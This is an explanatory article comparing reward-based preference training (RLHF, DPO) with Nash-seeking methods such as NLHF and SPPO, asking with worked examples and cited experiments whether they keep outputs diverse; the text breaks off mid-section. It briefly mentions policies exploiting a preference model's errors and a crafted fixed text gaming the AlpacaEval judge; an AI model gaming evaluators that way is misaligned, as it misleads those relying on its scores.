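# Does Nash-Seeking Preference Training Keep Language Model Outputs Diverse? The Empirical Evidence

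## Preference training, Nash equilibria and output diversity

Preference training adjusts a language model toward answers that people, or other models used in their place, choose over alternatives. It follows pretraining on large text collections and fine-tuning on example answers. The model can be treated as a *policy*, written π. For a prompt x, the policy assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x), and a user who asks the same question twice draws two samples from that distribution. Preference training shifts probability toward the favored answers and can shift it so far that nearly every sample gives the same answer, which is called collapse.

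The standard methods maximize a reward score. A newer family of methods, dating from 2023, aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. Because such a policy can be a mixture of several answers, many researchers expect these methods to keep outputs more varied.

### Maximizing a reward: RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from pairwise comparisons. Annotators see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. To turn these choices into a number that an algorithm can maximize, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that only the gap between two scores matters:

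P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to". Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. If one response scores higher by 1, its probability rises to about 73%, and if it scores higher by 3, to about 95%. A reward model is a neural network trained to assign scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

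The next step changes the policy so that it earns a high reward while staying near the reference policy μ, the model as it stood before preference training:

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ μ)

The expectation is over prompts from the training set and responses from π. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) over π's own outputs. It grows when π gives high probability to responses that μ would rarely produce, and β sets how heavily this is penalized. The usual optimizer is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, raises the probability of those that scored better than expected, and clips the updates so that no single step moves the policy far. PPO needs a lot of memory because it holds four models at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that predicts the expected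 score (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

The objective also has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ μ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The best policy is thus the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. For any β above zero, every response that μ could produce keeps some probability, so in theory reward maximization with a KL penalty also ends in a mixture. A smaller β concentrates that mixture on the responses with the highest rewards. If two responses are equally likely under μ and their rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lists preserving diversity among the penalty's purposes, along with keeping the policy in the region where the reward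 model is accurate.

The same paper uses the exact solution to remove the reward model altogether. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy straight to the comparisons:

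maximize over π: E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/μ(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/μ(y⁻|x)))]

Here y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one the annotator rejected. DPO has the same target as RLHF and relies on the same assumption about scores, but it needs no sampling during training. In iterative DPO, developers repeat this process, each time drawing new responses from the latest policy and labeling them. It is the reward-based method most similar to the Nash-seeking methods, which also work in rounds.

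### Replacing the reward with a preference model

A score for each response forces the responses into an order. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. Majorities are under no such constraint, even when each voter is perfectly consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore drop the score and train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and gives P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Averaging over responses from two policies gives the probability that one policy beats the other:

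P(π ≻ π') = E[P(y ≻ y' | x)], with y drawn from π and y' from π'

This sets up a two-player game. One player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π'), and the other picks π' and receives the remainder. The training target is

max over π, min over π', of P(π ≻ π'),

that is, the policy whose worst possible opponent does it the least harm. No policy can guarantee itself more than one half, because the opponent could always copy it, and a policy wins exactly half its comparisons against itself. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 ensures that some policy does guarantee one half. When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, has long known the same object as the minimax winner or von Neumann winner.

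A *pure* policy puts all its probability on one response to a given prompt. A *mixed* policy gives positive probability to more than one. Rock-paper-scissors shows why an equilibrium may have to mix. Suppose that response A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Such a loop is a *preference cycle*, or Condorcet cycle. A policy that always answers A loses every comparison to a policy that always answers C, so its guaranteed win rate is zero, and the same goes for always answering B or always answering C. Now let the policy draw each response with probability 1/3. Against an opponent that always answers A, it wins when it draws C, loses when it draws B and ties when it draws A:

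1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/2

The calculation gives the same result against B, C or any mixture of the three. No reward function could rank the responses this way, since it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four options, where three form a cycle and get probability 1/3 each, and the fourth gets zero.

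If A instead beats B and C with probability 60% each, A is a *majority winner*, or Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each alternative in a pairwise comparison. A policy that always answers A wins at least half its comparisons against any opponent, so the equilibrium is pure. B and C disappear from the output, although 40% of people prefer B to A and 40% prefer C to A. Whether the equilibrium mixes responses therefore depends on the preferences. Swamy and colleagues also note that when some reward function explains the preferences, the minimax winner is the same as the optimal policy for that reward.

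The version of the game that Munos and colleagues actually solve has a KL penalty for both players:

P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π' ‖ μ)

They prove that this regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. Since that policy must be the best reply to itself, the algebra behind the RLHF solution applies again and gives

π(y|x) ∝ μ(y|x) · exp(P(y ≻ π | x)/τ)

The equilibrium policy has the same form as the policy RLHF produces, except that a response's win rate against the policy itself replaces the reward. The policy can therefore stay mixed either because the preferences contain a cycle or because the penalty keeps it near a reference policy that was already varied. The second mechanism also exists in reward-based training.

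### The main Nash-seeking methods

Training two large models against each other would be costly and unstable. The game is symmetric, however, so one model can supply both sides, an arrangement called self-play. Training proceeds in rounds. In round t the current policy πₜ produces several responses to each prompt, the preference model compares them, and each response receives its win rate against the others. The update then shifts probability toward the winners:

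πₜ₊₁(y|x) ∝ πₜ(y|x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ | x))

η is the step size. A response that wins half its comparisons keeps roughly the same probability, and the next round starts from the new policy. With this plain update, the *average* of the policies from all rounds provably approaches the equilibrium, but the last iterate (the policy from the final round) may keep circling it.

Munos and colleagues call their approach Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Their algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids the circling. Each round's opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. In the idealized setting, where the algorithm can adjust every response's probability separately, the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the regularized game. Swamy and colleagues' Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) uses a response's share of wins against the model's other samples as an ordinary reinforcement-learning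 reward. They tested SPO on continuous control tasks, not on language models.

Despite the nearly identical name, SPPO is a separate method. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) designed it for language models in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. It fits the update above with a squared-error loss, and its convergence guarantee covers the average policy. *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO), by Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), adds a strong teacher's answers to the pool of samples and uses GPT-4 as the rater. Its practical version trains on pairs with a clear winner, using DPO's loss. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented it independently and describe that version as an iterative form of DPO that does not inherit the theoretical guarantees. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), by Zhang and colleagues,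 also learns from winner–loser pairs, but keeps a KL penalty toward the reference policy in the game.

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) modifies SPPO's loss by adding a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It reports response diversity alongside win rates, which few papers in this line of work do. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts the strength of each preference according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

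### PairRM and AlpacaEval 2.0

Many of these experiments share a recipe. Wu and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback, but none of its responses. The replication by Tang and colleagues follows the same scheme. It splits the prompts into three parts, uses one part in each round and draws five responses per prompt.

Training usually uses PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, to compare those responses. It compares two responses directly instead of scoring each alone. It takes little compute to run, and Tang and colleagues cite an evaluation that found it comparable to models ten times its size. They also warn that it may be wrong about responses unlike those in its training data, so a policy trained for many rounds can exploit its mistakes. PairRM also matters for diversity because the "human preferences" in these experiments are often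 its outputs, so any preference cycle that the equilibrium is supposed to respect has to be present in them.

Most papers evaluate their models with AlpacaEval 2.0. The trained model answers a fixed set of instructions, and a language-model judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, normally GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins. Rosset and colleagues report that it has a correlation of 0.93 to 0.98 with scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. Judges tend to pick longer answers, and a *length-controlled* win rate corrects for this statistically. The correction can be sizable. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, it lowers the win rate of an iterative-DPO model with unusually long answers from 30.2% to 26.4%, and raises that of the starting Mistral-7B model from 14.7% to 17.1%.

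On the length-controlled measure, the same Mistral-7B model scored 28.5% after three rounds of SPPO, compared with 22.3% for three rounds of iterative DPO. DNO raised another 7-billion-parameter model from 7% to 33%, using GPT-4's answers. Tsai and colleagues cite 42.6% for INPO, which started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model and used no proprietary model in training.

None of these figures measures variety. AlpacaEval scores one answer per instruction, so it doesn't penalize a policy that would give the identical answer a hundred times. In an extreme case cited by Tsai and colleagues, a "model" that returned one fixed, specially crafted text to every instruction reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

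### What "diversity" refers to

Papers on preference training use "diversity" to mean at least three things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

One kind of diversity is per-prompt diversity, or how much responses to the same prompt differ from one another. It is the kind that collapse destroys, and someone who asks a model for ten story ideas in ten separate conversations notices at once when it is missing.

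Another is the variety of human opinion that a model represents. Munos and colleagues mean this kind when they argue that the Nash solution fits "the diversity of human preferences" better than the reward-based one. Their example has three responses and three types of people. Each type holds one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent: type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. If the types are equally common, each preferred response wins two-thirds of the time, so the preferences form a cycle. Suppose instead that type 1's share is 1/3 − ε, for a small ε, and the other two types share the difference. A Bradley–Terry reward model then scores y₁ slightly above the rest, and a policy that maximizes this reward with no KL penalty always answers y₁. The Nash equilibrium gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each, and y₃ a probability of 1/3 − ε.

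In that example, a model that varies its output also represents more people, but either can happen without the other. A single even-handed answer that sets out three positions represents three groups, even if the model repeats it word for word every time. A model can also produce many varied answers that appeal to only one group.

The last sense is variety of wording. A common measure is Self-BLEU, the average overlap in word sequences between each response and the others, so a lower score means more varied text. Tang and colleagues compute it over the first 200 tokens of each of 16 responses per prompt. Self-BLEU would rate 16 essays that defend the same thesis in different words as diverse, and 16 one-line travel tips that differ only in the city they name as repetitive, though a traveler would probably find the tips more varied. A good deal of the available evidence concerns wording because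 wording is much easier to count than ideas.

Swamy and colleagues warn that reward models often lead to "a collapse in generation diversity", and a survey by Wang and colleagues lists a narrowed set of responses among the problems that Nash learning addresses. Both statements contrast reward maximization with the exact equilibrium. Developers, however, release a policy trained with a few rounds of approximate updates, typically using a small preference model and taking the last iterate. The question is whether that policy gives more varied answers to the same prompt than PPO or DPO would have produced from the same starting model.

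## The case that Nash-seeking training keeps outputs varied

The main reason to expect Nash-seeking training to preserve variety is how it treats disagreement over which answer is best. A policy that only maximizes reward gives everyone the top-scoring answer, even if its lead is narrow. At a Nash equilibrium, the policy spreads probability over several answers whenever no single answer beats all the others.

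Munos and colleagues also use their example with three types of people to show that the equilibrium is more stable than the reward-maximizing policy. The reward-maximizing policy always answers y₁ when type 1 is slightly rarer than the other types, and always y₂ when type 1 is slightly more common, so a tiny change in who took part in the survey can replace every answer the model gives. At the equilibrium, raising type 1's share from 32.3% to 34.3% lowers the probability of y₁ by only one percentage point and raises that of y₃ by two.

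### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term *preference collapse* for cases where minority preferences have almost no effect on a trained model's output. In their simplest example, 51% of people prefer response y₁ to response y₂. An accurate reward model scores y₁ higher by log(51/49), or 0.04. Expected reward is a weighted average of the two scores, so the policy that maximizes it outputs y₁ every time, even though 49% of people prefer y₂. More data would not help, because the reward model is already correct. Earlier work had often attributed such bias to reward models that oversimplify people's preferences or overfit the data.

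A KL penalty prevents the jump to 100–0, but Xiao and colleagues argue that it introduces a bias of its own. With two responses and β = 1, the RLHF solution reduces to

odds of y₁ after training = odds of y₁ under the reference policy × odds of y₁ among people

Suppose 60% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, but the reference policy gives y₁ only 1% of the probability it assigns to the pair. Training raises that share to only 1.5%. When the reference policy's share is that close to 0 or 1, people's preferences hardly affect the trained policy, and replacing the KL divergence with a related measure does not remove the problem.

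Xiao and colleagues found such lopsided shares in random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policy's share was often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is responsible. The probability of a text shrinks with every additional word, so a short response can be far more probable than a long one. If they are right, the measurement is weak evidence about opinions, because a model can express the same opinion in many texts of different lengths.

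Their remedy keeps the reward and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to spread its probability across responses. With the right bonus, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so a 51–49 preference split stays 51–49. On Llama-2-7B, a version adapted to natural text reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. Entropy, their measure of output diversity, also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, so a policy can evidently follow people's preferences more closely without varying its answers more.

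Their analysis supports half of the case for Nash-seeking training. It explains why reward maximization discards minority preferences, but the regularized Nash equilibrium also multiplies by the reference policy and so inherits the same bias. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue against relying on a KL penalty because it yields only a midpoint between people's preferences and an unaligned pretrained model. The variety that survives comes from the pretraining text and need not reflect what people disagree about. The Nash target can produce variety from the preferences themselves, without a penalty.

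### A preference cycle worked through

Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 70%. The table lists how often each response wins and the result of the calculation below.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the other two | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 30% | 45% | 1/2 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 80% | 60% | 1/3 |
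| C | 70% | 20% | 50% | 45% | 1/6 |

Let the equilibrium policy answer A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. No response can win more than half its comparisons against this policy, because an opponent could then always give that response and come out ahead. The policy also wins exactly half its comparisons against itself, and that half is an average over the responses it uses. If none of them is above one half and the average is one half, each must be at exactly one half:

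A: 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.3c = 0.5
B: 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.8c = 0.5
C: 0.7a + 0.2b + 0.5c = 0.5

Since a + b + c = 1, subtracting 0.5(a + b + c) from both sides of the first equation leaves 0.1b = 0.2c, so b = 2c. The second equation leaves 0.3c = 0.1a, so a = 3c. The probabilities are therefore 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Putting them back confirms the result:

A: 0.250 + 0.200 + 0.050 = 0.5
B: 0.200 + 0.167 + 0.133 = 0.5
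C: 0.350 + 0.067 + 0.083 = 0.5

A gets the highest probability even though it wins only 45% of its comparisons with the other two. B's 80% win rate over C is the most lopsided result in the cycle, and only A beats B, so the policy must choose A often enough to stop an opponent from winning more than half the time by always answering B. In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%.

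Now suppose we fit a Bradley–Terry reward to the same preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduce a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that, with unlimited data and every pair sampled equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by *Borda count*, the sum of a response's win rates against all the others. This happens because the best-fitting scores must reproduce each response's total number of wins, even if they get individual contests wrong. The totals here are 0.9 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.9 for C, so A and C tie, and B scores log(1.5), or about 0.41, above them. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 60% of the time, when in fact A beats B 60% of the time.

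Without a KL penalty, RLHF would always answer B, and an opponent that always answered A would win 60% of the comparisons. With a KL penalty of weight β and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, RLHF would answer B 43% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1.

The reward also depends on which pairs the annotators happened to see. Munos and colleagues count this as a separate weakness of reward models, since a preference model estimates the preference for each pair directly and its output should hardly depend on how often each pair appeared. In the example, the fitted reward ranks C first if the dataset contains no comparisons between B and C, and A first if it contains none between C and A. Any of the three can end up as the only answer without a change in anyone's preferences.

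### When the equilibrium has to mix

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, identify exactly which preferences force a mixed equilibrium. They assume that no two responses tie and let the KL penalty shrink to zero, so any mixing must come from the preferences. Under those conditions, a pure equilibrium exists if and only if there is a majority winner, and that winner is then the only equilibrium. Without a majority winner, every equilibrium is mixed and covers at least three responses.

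If no response beats every other response in a majority of comparisons, each response loses to some other. A policy that always gives the same response then can't be a Nash equilibrium, just as always playing rock can't be one in rock-paper-scissors. If one response does beat all the others, a policy that sometimes gives a different response wins less than half its comparisons against that response.

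The minimum of three follows from the same condition as the worked example, that no response can have a win rate above one half against the equilibrium mixture. If the mixture had only two responses, one would beat the other, since no two responses tie. The stronger response would tie with itself and beat the weaker one, so its win rate against the mixture would be above one half. The theorem therefore gives fairly strong support to the case for varied outputs, because once the preferences rule out a single answer, the equilibrium must include at least three.

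A cycle among the responses keeps outputs varied only if it is at the top. The responses always contain a smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it, and the equilibrium uses only members of that group, though not necessarily all of them. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth wins 53%, 52% and 51% of comparisons against them, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth.

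Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same idea to explain why the theory applies to long texts. No single summary of the French Revolution is likely to beat every other possible summary, but there may be a group of good summaries that a majority prefers to any summary outside the group. A policy that stays within this group can give different summaries to different users.

### How often a majority winner exists

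If a majority winner is what makes the equilibrium pure, the natural next question is how often there is one. Liu and colleagues answer it for a random model of opinion. A fixed number of labelers, m, each rank all n responses independently. Every response has a positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from what remains, and continues to the end of the list. This is the *Luce model*. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds, so no response can become overwhelmingly more attractive than the rest as n grows. A majority of the m labelers decides each contest. Then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

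P(a majority winner exists) ≈ n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three labelers, the probability falls like 1/√n. For five it falls like n^(−2/3), and for any even number like 1/n. Multiplying the number of responses by 100 therefore cuts the chance of a majority winner by a factor of roughly 10 with three labelers, 22 with five and 100 with four or six.

A rough calculation for three labelers with equal weights shows where the exponent comes from. A majority winner cannot have any rival above it on two of the three lists. If a response is in the top fraction u of every list, a given rival ranks above it on two particular lists with probability about u². With about n rivals, the response is likely to win only if u is around 1/√n or smaller. The chance of ranking that high on all three lists is about (1/√n)³. Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the probability that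 a majority winner exists is about n · n^(−3/2) = 1/√n.

Lisa Sauermann obtained this rate in 2022 for odd numbers of labelers and equal weights. Liu and colleagues show that it still holds when some responses are more popular than others, as long as the weights stay within their bounds. A favored response may be more likely to win at any given n, but its advantage does not stop the probability from going to zero. The labelers also don't all have to follow the model. With five labelers, one may submit any ranking.

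Preference cycles are even more likely under the same model. The probability that at least one exists approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, and any cycle means that no reward function can match every majority preference. Tsai and colleagues cite this result as a reason to go beyond reward-based training. For diversity, however, the slower rate is the relevant one, because a cycle among weaker responses leaves the equilibrium pure.

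Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation with three to six labelers and 100 to 400 responses, in which one response had 1 to about 1.65 times the weight of the others. For each setting, they drew a million sets of rankings and counted how often that response was the majority winner. The estimates closely followed the predicted rate of n^(−m/⌈m/2⌉). This rate is for one given response, and summing over all n responses restores the missing factor of n. The simulation confirms the formula under its own assumptions, but it involved no human judgments or language model.

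The theorem depends heavily on those assumptions. In a Luce model, the probability that a random labeler prefers one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. With unequal weights and an unlimited number of labelers, the response with the largest weight would beat every other response, and there would be no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because a few labelers with somewhat random rankings compare an ever-growing list of responses.

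Cycles are much less common in short lists. With three responses there are six possible rankings, and Liu and colleagues estimate that only about 6% of the ways to divide a population among those rankings produce a cycle. Whether real preference data resemble the long list or the short one is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues add that annotators usually rank only a few responses and that developers stop training before it converges, so the collapse they predict for RLHF would be partial in practice.

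### Maximal lotteries

Social choice theorists had reasons to favor this kind of mixture long before language models. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, and it is now called a *maximal lottery*. The margin of one option over another is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A lottery assigns a probability to each option, and it is maximal if its expected margin over any other lottery is never negative.

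Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the unregularized NLHF equilibrium is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random. The condition is needed because their objective counts an indifferent person as half a vote for each answer, while NLHF uses a record of choices. The equivalence would fail if indifferent people tended to pick whichever answer appeared first, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomizing the order.

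This connection lets advocates of Nash-seeking training borrow results from voting theory. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no deterministic voting rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that the choice between two options should not depend on how voters feel about a third. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that a rule can satisfy versions of these conditions if it outputs probabilities. Under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, only one such rule also treats all voters equally, and its top choice is the maximal lottery. On this view, a fair way of combining preferences produces varied outputs when people are divided, so no separate diversity bonus is needed.

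Adding near-copies of an option should also leave the outcome unchanged, which matters particularly for text because every answer has many paraphrases. If we add two paraphrases of A that perform exactly like it to the earlier example, A and its paraphrases together still have a probability of 1/2 at equilibrium, B has 1/3 and C has 1/6. But the Borda counts are now 1.9 for each version of A, 2.0 for B and 2.3 for C. A reward fitted to uniformly sampled pairs would rank C first instead of B, and unregularized RLHF would switch all its answers to C. The equilibrium preserves the balance between ideas in this example, but it doesn't determine how varied the wording is, since any division of the 1/2 among the three versions of A is equally good.

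*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning without training the model. The usual method, *best-of-N*, draws N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. The paper proposes Best-of-Nash, which also draws N responses but has a preference model compare every pair. It then solves the resulting game exactly by linear programming to get a probability for each response. If the three samples were A, B and C, best-of-N with the fitted reward would always return B, while Best-of-Nash would return A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time.

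### The three-color experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that was pretrained but not instruction-tuned. They trained one copy with PPO and another with SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, and turned a third into the reward model for PPO. They prompted the model for its favorite color out of red, blue and green, and supplied the beginning of the answer so that it only had to add one word.

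The preferences came from small simulated populations whose members each had a fixed ranking of three colors. To create a comparison, the researchers picked two colors at random, drew a member of the population and recorded which color that member preferred. Each dataset contained 2,048 such comparisons. In the table, R, G and B stand for the colors, and "R > G > B" is a ranking from best to worst.

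| Simulated population | Structure | PPO's output | SPO's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter each with R > G > B, G > B > R and B > R > G | Preference cycle | One color always (green in the run shown) | Each color about 33% of the time |
| Two voters with R > G > B, three with B > R > G | Blue is the majority winner | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| Two voters with R > B, three with B > R; no green option | Blue is the majority winner | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |

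In the cyclic population, all three colors have the same Borda count, so a perfect reward model would score them equally. In practice, random variation in the data and in training gives one color a slight lead, and PPO then trains the language model to choose that color every time, as in the 51–49 example. SPO instead reached the even mixture that the theory predicts.

In the second population, three of the five voters put blue first, so blue beats both other colors. Red has the highest Borda count, with 7 wins to blue's 6 and green's 2, because nobody ranks it last. PPO settled on red and SPO on blue. SPO's answer has majority support, but its output was no more varied than PPO's. Without green, both methods answered blue. Adding green changed PPO's answer to red, even though no voter had changed their mind about red and blue.

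The table is not a clean comparison of SPO and PPO, because their training settings differed in ways that favor variety under SPO. The researchers raised SPO's entropy bonus to encourage exploration and made 10% of every batch a uniform sample of the three colors. PPO had neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. SPO also used the exact share of voters who preferred one color to another, while PPO used a learned reward model. SPO ran for 30 epochs and PPO for 4, with different batch sizes and learning rates.

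These differences matter most for the cyclic result. An entropy bonus pushes a policy toward equal probabilities, which are also the equilibrium of this particular cycle, so SPO could have reached one-third each partly because of the bonus. The majority-winner result is some reassurance, since SPO still concentrated on blue there with the same settings. A better test would use an uneven cycle like the worked example, where an entropy bonus pulls toward 1/3 each but the equilibrium is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Another useful control would be PPO with a comparable entropy bonus. An even mixture there would show that variety doesn't require the Nash objective.

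A one-word answer space lets researchers know every possible answer and the exact equilibrium, and read the policy's probabilities directly. The test shows that a 2-billion-parameter language model can hold a stable mixture when its training signal calls for one, which was not obvious because such models collapse so readily.

The three-color experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary responses. Training can sample each color thousands of times, but it will never encounter most possible essays, and no one can add a uniform sample of them to each batch. There are also no vote shares for essays that no one has compared, so a preference model has to estimate them, and its errors can create a false majority winner or hide a real one. The earlier summarization experiments that Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite as evidence on realistic text measure how often a judge prefers each model's summaries,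 not how varied the summaries are.

Diversity is also easier to judge with colors than with essays. A model that outputs each of three colors a third of the time is plainly producing varied outputs, but three equally likely essays may express the same ideas in different words.

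## The case that the Nash target does not protect diversity

The results in favor of the Nash target depend on the equilibrium mixing responses, which is guaranteed only if no response beats all the others and no two responses tie. Training also has to reach that equilibrium. Each condition has drawn objections. Another objection is that a mixture need not reflect how many people prefer each answer.

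### A majority of 51% is enough

Suppose again that 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂. Against an opponent that always answers y₁, a policy that answers y₁ with probability p wins

0.5p + 0.49(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.01(1 − p)

of its comparisons. Only p = 1 brings this up to one half, so the only equilibrium always answers y₁. An even mixture would win 49.5%, but the definition of an equilibrium takes no account of how small a loss is. The 49% who prefer y₂ never get it, just as under reward maximization without a penalty.

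Changing the payoff doesn't help much. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, let a function Ψ transform each preference probability before it enters the game. Ψ(t) = t gives the original game, and Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)) gives reward maximization if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the equilibrium always answers with the majority winner, whenever one exists, if and only if

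Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

This condition does not depend on the size of the majorities. Shi and colleagues count this as robustness, since a preference model can misjudge every margin and still lead to the right winner if it identifies which response each majority prefers. For the same reason, a 51% majority excludes the minority's preferred response as completely as a 99% majority does.

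The result also limits the stability that Munos and colleagues claim for the equilibrium. In their cyclic example, small changes in the population change the output slightly. With only two responses, a shift in preferences from 51–49 to 49–51 switches the output entirely from one response to the other. A small preference model such as PairRM is unlikely to be accurate to within a percentage point, so when two answers are almost equally popular, its errors may determine which one the trained model gives.

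A defender can reply that reward maximization without a penalty gives a single response to every prompt, apart from exact ties in the scores, whereas the Nash target does so only where there is a majority winner. Social choice theorists also generally regard choosing the majority winner as a virtue. If Liu and colleagues are right that majority winners become rare as the list of responses grows, the Nash target will seldom give a single response. However, their theorem assumes there are only a few labelers, and the Nash target adds no variety where a reward model describes people's preferences correctly.

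### When several responses are equally good

If a user asks for the name of a fruit and people like "apple", "pear" and "plum" equally, every comparison is 50–50 and every policy wins half its comparisons against every other policy. Every policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium, including one that always answers "apple". Liu and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that no two responses tie, but users most want variety when a request has many equally good answers.

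The training update does nothing to restore variety in such a case. A response that wins exactly half its comparisons keeps its current probability, however high or low. In practice, developers estimate win rates from a handful of samples, so the estimates contain errors. If "apple" happens to score 52% in one round, its probability goes up, and later rounds don't systematically bring it back down. If the errors are independent, the log-odds between two tied responses follow a random walk, and their typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

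Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy test in which the "responses" are points in a plane. Many points share a high reward, and the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over the plane. Over successive rounds, SPPO's samples tended to gather at a single point in the high-reward area. RSPO, with a forward KL penalty toward the reference policy, kept its samples in several parts of that area.

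The test shows little more than that collapse can happen without a majority winner. Tang and colleagues plot the samples but do not measure their spread. They did not run a reward-based method on the same problem, so PPO or DPO might have collapsed just as fast. The spread under RSPO is also unsurprising, because a forward KL penalty toward a uniform policy rises steeply wherever the trained policy's probability approaches zero.

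One could object that exact ties hardly ever occur. As Shi and colleagues point out, an odd number of labelers rules them out, and a more precise comparison can break any that remain. Whether this preserves diversity depends on how the ties break. Suppose a fair coin decides each comparison independently. With three responses, there are eight possible outcomes, of which two are cycles and six have a majority winner. With n responses, the probability of a majority winner is n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is only 2% for ten responses, so a mixed equilibrium would be very likely. But if people, or the preference model, slightly prefer longer answers in general, that preference ranks all ten responses by length, and the longest becomes the majority winner.

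### Matching the population's preferences

Even a mixed equilibrium may give an answer much more or much less often than its popularity would suggest. A stricter standard, *preference matching*, asks for the proportions that Xiao and colleagues' entropy bonus produces. For Bradley–Terry preferences, these are

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y')),

with the sum running over all responses y'. Shi and colleagues asked whether any choice of payoff could make this policy the equilibrium.

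Let αᵢⱼ be the first player's payoff when it gives response i and the opponent gives response j, and let the target π* assign positive probability to all n responses. The theorem considers payoffs that meet two conditions:

- When both players give the same response, the payoff is always the same constant C.
- Otherwise the payoff is f(π*ᵢ/π*ⱼ), where f is a smooth function that stays the same for all pairs, all targets and all values of n.

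The second condition reflects the information available in comparison data. Under Bradley–Terry, people prefer i to j with probability π*ᵢ/(π*ᵢ + π*ⱼ), which depends only on the ratio π*ᵢ/π*ⱼ. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff of this kind makes π* the only equilibrium for every target.

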